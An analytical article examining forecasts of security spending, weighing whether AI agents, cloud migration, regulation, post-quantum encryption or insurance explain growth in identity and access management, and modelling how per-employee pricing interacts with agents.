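Spending on tools designed to secure AI is still small. Gartner (2026) expects it to rise from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $4.8 billion in 2027, or from 1.1% to 1.7% of Gartner's total for security spending. The increase is about 7% of the total's growth in 2027. These tools include software that monitors employees' use of AI and gateways that filter what passes between a company and an AI model. Companies also buy ordinary identity and access management (IAM) for their agents, so the share of security spending due to AI is higher than these percentages.

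IDC puts spending on securing AI at $58.3 billion in 2027, which is 12 times Gartner's figure and 16% of IDC's total for all security spending. The two firms must be counting very different things, so Crosby's claim that AI is driving the growth is hard to test from market totals.

Several other causes are easier to identify:

- **Cloud migration:** Gartner (2025) attributed the fast growth of security software to companies moving their systems to the cloud. Its forecast for 2027 has software that checks cloud settings growing by 29.1%. Spending on software that monitors the use of cloud services is due to rise by 25%, but companies also use it to watch employees' AI use, so the two causes overlap.
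- **Regulation:** Perini and Soltysik cite new European rules on security and AI. According to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $246.2B Security Forecast shows 10 categories growing 2x to 3x* (2026), software for managing customers' consent to data use was growing by 22.1%, slightly faster than Crosby's figure for IAM.
- **New encryption:** Gartner raised its forecast for firewall growth in 2027 from 7.8% to 13.4% because many installed firewalls can't run encryption designed to resist quantum computers, Software Strategies Blog reported. It raised no other product's growth rate in that update.
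- **Ordinary account theft:** Only 23% of the outside suppliers in Verizon's data had fully fixed missing or badly configured multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password.
- **Insurance:** At the conference where Crosby spoke, one exhibitor offered to certify companies' security and help them get better insurance terms, according to CRN's *13 Cool New MSP Tools For AI, Security And IT Operations* (2026). A company might improve its login security for that reason alone.

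The timing also suggests that AI is only part of the explanation. Security and identity already led growth in software and services in 2025, when companies were using fewer AI agents. Circana reported that the category grew by nearly 5% that year.

Gartner's forecast for the different kinds of IAM gives the AI explanation some support. Spending on user authentication, which checks that people are who they claim to be, is forecast to grow by only 2.7% in 2027. Spending on privileged access management, which controls the most powerful accounts, is forecast to grow by 11.7%, and spending on software for reviewing who has which rights by 10.8%. A general price rise would increase spending on all three, whereas growth in the number of AI agents should mostly increase spending on the last two. But those two also protect human administrators' accounts from ordinary theft, so their faster growth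 doesn't prove that AI is the cause.

### Whether security spending is discretionary

Budget surveys show that companies do economise on security, although CRN paraphrased Crosby as saying that they increasingly don't consider it a discretionary part of the budget. Average security budgets grew by 4% in 2025, half the 2024 rate and the slowest in five years (Hildreth, 2025, *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report*). Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years* (2025) reported that only 47% of security chiefs got any increase, down from 62%, and 39% had flat budgets. Steve Martano of Artico Search, which worked on the survey, said that security budgets were "not immune to macro conditions" (BetaNews, *Cybersecurity budget growth hits a five-year low*).

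The slowdown affected large companies too. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) found slower budget growth in 2025 among 355 security chiefs at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Marsala's *Sector Overview* (2025) reported that Gartner had cut its forecast for that year's growth in security spending from 12.4% to 10.7% because of uncertainty. Forrester's *2026 Security Budgets And Priorities Benchmarks, Global* (2026) concluded that the unsettled economy had affected security budgets.

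Planned increases for 2026 were larger, at least in a survey by Exabeam, which sells SIEM software. Of 750 IT decision-makers, 95% planned to increase their security budgets and 74% expected increases of 10% or more, according to TechIntelPro's *Exabeam Report* (2026). Retail and hospitality companies' security spending rose from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue in 2025, but most changes were gradual, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*.

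Budget growth of 4% and market growth of more than 10% can both be right. Suppose a company spends $600,000 of its $1 million security budget on staff and other costs and $400,000 on software. If the budget grows by 4% and all the new money goes to software, software spending rises by 10%, to $440,000, while the company hires nobody. The surveys also count every company equally, whereas a few very large customers can have a large effect on the market total.

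That example, with more security software and no new staff, is Crosby's forecast on a small scale. Infosecurity Magazine reported that slow budget growth had reduced hiring by security teams. But advertisements for cybersecurity jobs in the G7 countries were 9.5% higher from October 2025 to March 2026 than a year earlier, according to Indeed data cited in Cisco's report. Security may therefore be one of the fields where AI creates work for people, although employers say they struggle to find beginners with the right skills.

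Small companies, many of which are customers of managed service providers (MSPs), are the least likely to treat identity protection as essential. Robert Sharp, chief executive of Hennge, which sells identity protection for small businesses, told CRN that the main question for MSPs whose customers have never bought such a product is "How am I going to sell this?" MSPs wouldn't need to ask that if their customers saw the spending as compulsory.

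Security spending is probably one of the last things companies cut, and few seem to have reduced it even in 2025. Companies can still postpone purchases when business is weak. If a recession came in 2027, security sales would probably grow more slowly rather than fall.

### Fewer employees and more agents

The two parts of Crosby's forecast have opposite effects on sales of identity and access management (IAM). Sellers often charge per employee, so slow hiring holds back their revenue. AI agents add identities to manage, but sellers earn more only if they charge for those identities.

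Take a company that pays $6 a month for each of its 1,000 employees, or $72,000 a year. It doesn't replace 100 people who leave, and it starts using 300 agents.

| Monthly charge per agent | Yearly IAM bill |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $64,800 |
| $1 | $68,400 |
| $2 | $72,000 |
| $6 | $86,400 |

The seller breaks even at $2 per agent, a third of the price for an employee. More generally, its revenue stays the same when

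number of agents × price per agent = employees lost × price per employee

A monthly charge may not suit agents, because companies commonly use short-lived ones, as NIST notes. Sellers might instead charge for each action an agent takes. They could also include agents in a higher price per employee, but their revenue would then still depend on how many people their customers employ.

Across the whole economy, the loss from slow hiring is small compared with the growth Crosby reported. US payrolls grew by about 0.5% in the year to November 2026. If the number of employees at resellers' customers grew at that rate, IAM revenue per employee must have risen by about 20% (1.21 / 1.005 = 1.204), through higher prices, additional products, new customers or charges for agents. Even if AI cut employment by 1.2% over three years, as American executives expected, sellers would lose only about 1.2% of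 their revenue from per-employee charges. The problem is more serious for a seller whose customers are mostly software companies or call centres, where AI may replace far more of the staff.

It is also serious for MSPs that charge per user. They may have more work when a customer replaces employees with agents, because somebody has to review the agents' rights and investigate alerts about them. Unless these MSPs change their contracts to charge for agents, Crosby's security forecast could come true without them earning more.

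### Spending more without becoming safer

Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations did more patching in 2025, but the share of critical software flaws they fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%. The median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation also had 50% more critical flaws to fix. For example, an organisation that fixed 38 of 100 flaws in the first year and 39 of 150 in the second would have fixed one more flaw, but its share would have fallen from 38% to 26%. Verizon's researchers blamed this backlog more than AI for the rise in attacks through software flaws, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

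The average cost of a breach in IBM's study also rose, by 12% to $4.99 million, and the time needed to find and contain one rose for the first time in five years, to 247 days. The extra spending may still have limited the damage, since attacks also increased. IBM found that breaches cost $1.93 million less at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security than at those that used none. But such organisations may be better run in other ways, and IBM sells those tools.

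Gartner found that only 39% of security chiefs saw a significant return across 13 uses of AI in security, according to Software Strategies Blog. More than half said sellers' exaggerated promises had led to costly rework.

Many of the weaknesses NIST describes come from how companies set up accounts, and buying software won't fix them on its own. A company can buy an expensive IAM product and still let its mailbox agent export the whole customer database. It would learn more about its security by counting how many of its agents have a named owner and only the rights they need, and by measuring how long it takes to cut an agent off from every system.
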